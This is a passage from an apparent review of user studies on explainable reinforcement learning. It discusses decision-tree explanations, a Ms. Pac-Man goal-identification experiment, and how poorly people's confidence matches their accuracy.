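The paper concludes that its method preserves human comprehension and trust. However, it charts the distribution of answers and ratings without giving an overall accuracy or average trust rating in the text. The study also had no comparison group that saw a different explanation or none, so it can't show whether the tree improved people's predictions or made their trust more appropriate.

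The questions also don't fit the tree printed in the paper, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but the tree's first split uses feature 13. They do fit a tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), so the later study appears to have tested that tree. The earlier version also reports a study of the same design, with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

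In one of the four questions participants had to answer, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. The first split in the earlier tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. It is, so the reader goes left. Features 4 and 2 are also below their thresholds of 2,305 and 6,695, so the reader goes left twice more and arrives at action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can follow the tree without knowing what its features stand for, and the researchers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. A participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether the agent was chasing a ghost or avoiding one. High accuracy would therefore show that people can follow the tree, but not that they understand the agent's goal.

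Someone who follows the tree perfectly also predicts the agent only as well as the tree imitates it. For one agent in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states, so that person would predict the wrong action in the other 22%. LunarLander would have been a better choice for the user study because its features have names such as vertical speed and angle. Participants could have tried to predict when the tree fires an engine and to explain why.

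### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* used the same game to test whether people could identify what an agent was trained to pursue. The researchers trained four agents. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, which encouraged it to die quickly.

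One hundred people recruited online saw moments from these agents' games with four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training;
- a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 time steps;
- a sentence describing its next action;
- an importance map of the screen for that action.

Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, choosing from the four goals and stating their confidence. The table combines the answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

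| Explanation | Correct goal | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Average rating of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so only the video helped much with all four goals. Most of the advantage of showing expected rewards came from the agent that tried to lose its life, which people identified about half the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with expected rewards averaged about 30%.

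The importance maps were sometimes misleading. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People seem to have assumed that a highlighted ghost or dot mattered to the agent for the same reason it would matter to them. The Pong agents' maps were also misleading because they gave no sign of the shortcut.

Even with the videos, people misidentified the agent's goal almost half the time. When the goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose "energy pills and ghosts" than the right answer. The two strategies overlap, because an agent on its way to an energy pill also eats the dots in its path. A short recording can be consistent with several goals, as the CoinRun agent's training runs were.

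The video shows the agent's behaviour, not its network's internal workings. Its success suggests that people may learn more from watching an agent than from some popular summaries of its computations. The study did not test whether a decoded image of the agent's latent goal would do better. It also had no group that saw the game moments without any explanation, so it could not measure how much each explanation added.

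### Keeping the agent's ability the same

If an agent with readable goals is also better at its task, people may predict its behavior more accurately just because it is competent. For example, they can assume that a competent agent will reach the coin even if they never look at its goal. A fair test of a representation therefore has to compare agents of equal ability, or show different people different information about the same agent.

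The Ms. Pac-Man study meets this condition when it compares explanations, because the same four agents appear with every kind of explanation, but not when it compares goals. With the video, people identified the pill-and-ghost agent 69.3% of the time and the dot-eating agent 40.5% of the time. Some of this difference could come from how well each agent had learned its task, and the researchers noticed that their agents occasionally made poor moves.

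The logic experiments had no trained agent, so their results reflect how people handle the rules, not how well an agent follows them. In the first experiment, participants saw the rules in different formats. In the second, the groups differed only in whether they had to draw paths and whether a program checked the paths.

In the slider experiments, a model that can draw only a limited range of digits gives people fewer pictures to search through, so they may find the target by luck more often. The independent-numbers VAE reproduced digits less accurately than the plain autoencoder, which may have made its targets easier to hit. But the size of the search space can't explain two other results. The model with labels reproduced digits more accurately than the independent-numbers VAE, and people still did better with it. For the curves, the model with the true factors could draw every target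 exactly and had the highest success rate.

Singh and colleagues' coffee-making experiment also kept the agent fixed, so a more capable agent can't explain why the group with extra images made better diagnoses.

### Feeling sure and being right

People's confidence often predicted their accuracy poorly. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, they were confident in more than half of their answers based on the next action, but only 28% of those answers were correct, barely above chance. When they felt very confident, they were right 21% of the time. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

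In the first logic experiment, participants overall were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. The 13 people most familiar with formal logic were highly confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Hurley and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in any of their groups. An expert's confidence that a set of rules is safe may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

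People may also be able to use a code that they find confusing. When the digit model with labels went from five continuous latent numbers to ten, students' average rating of how well they understood the numbers fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5, but people recruited online matched almost as many targets as before. This comparison is limited because the ratings and the matching results came from different groups, and only five students rated each version.

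Ratings and accuracy sometimes improve together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how a team of agents would carry out its tasks. Participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline, and rated them more highly. The new explanations separated what was certain to happen from what was only possible, which the researchers think helped people predict which tasks the team would do.

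In that experiment, readers could have identified the better explanation from the ratings alone. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, even though the video helped them identify the right goal nearly twice as often.
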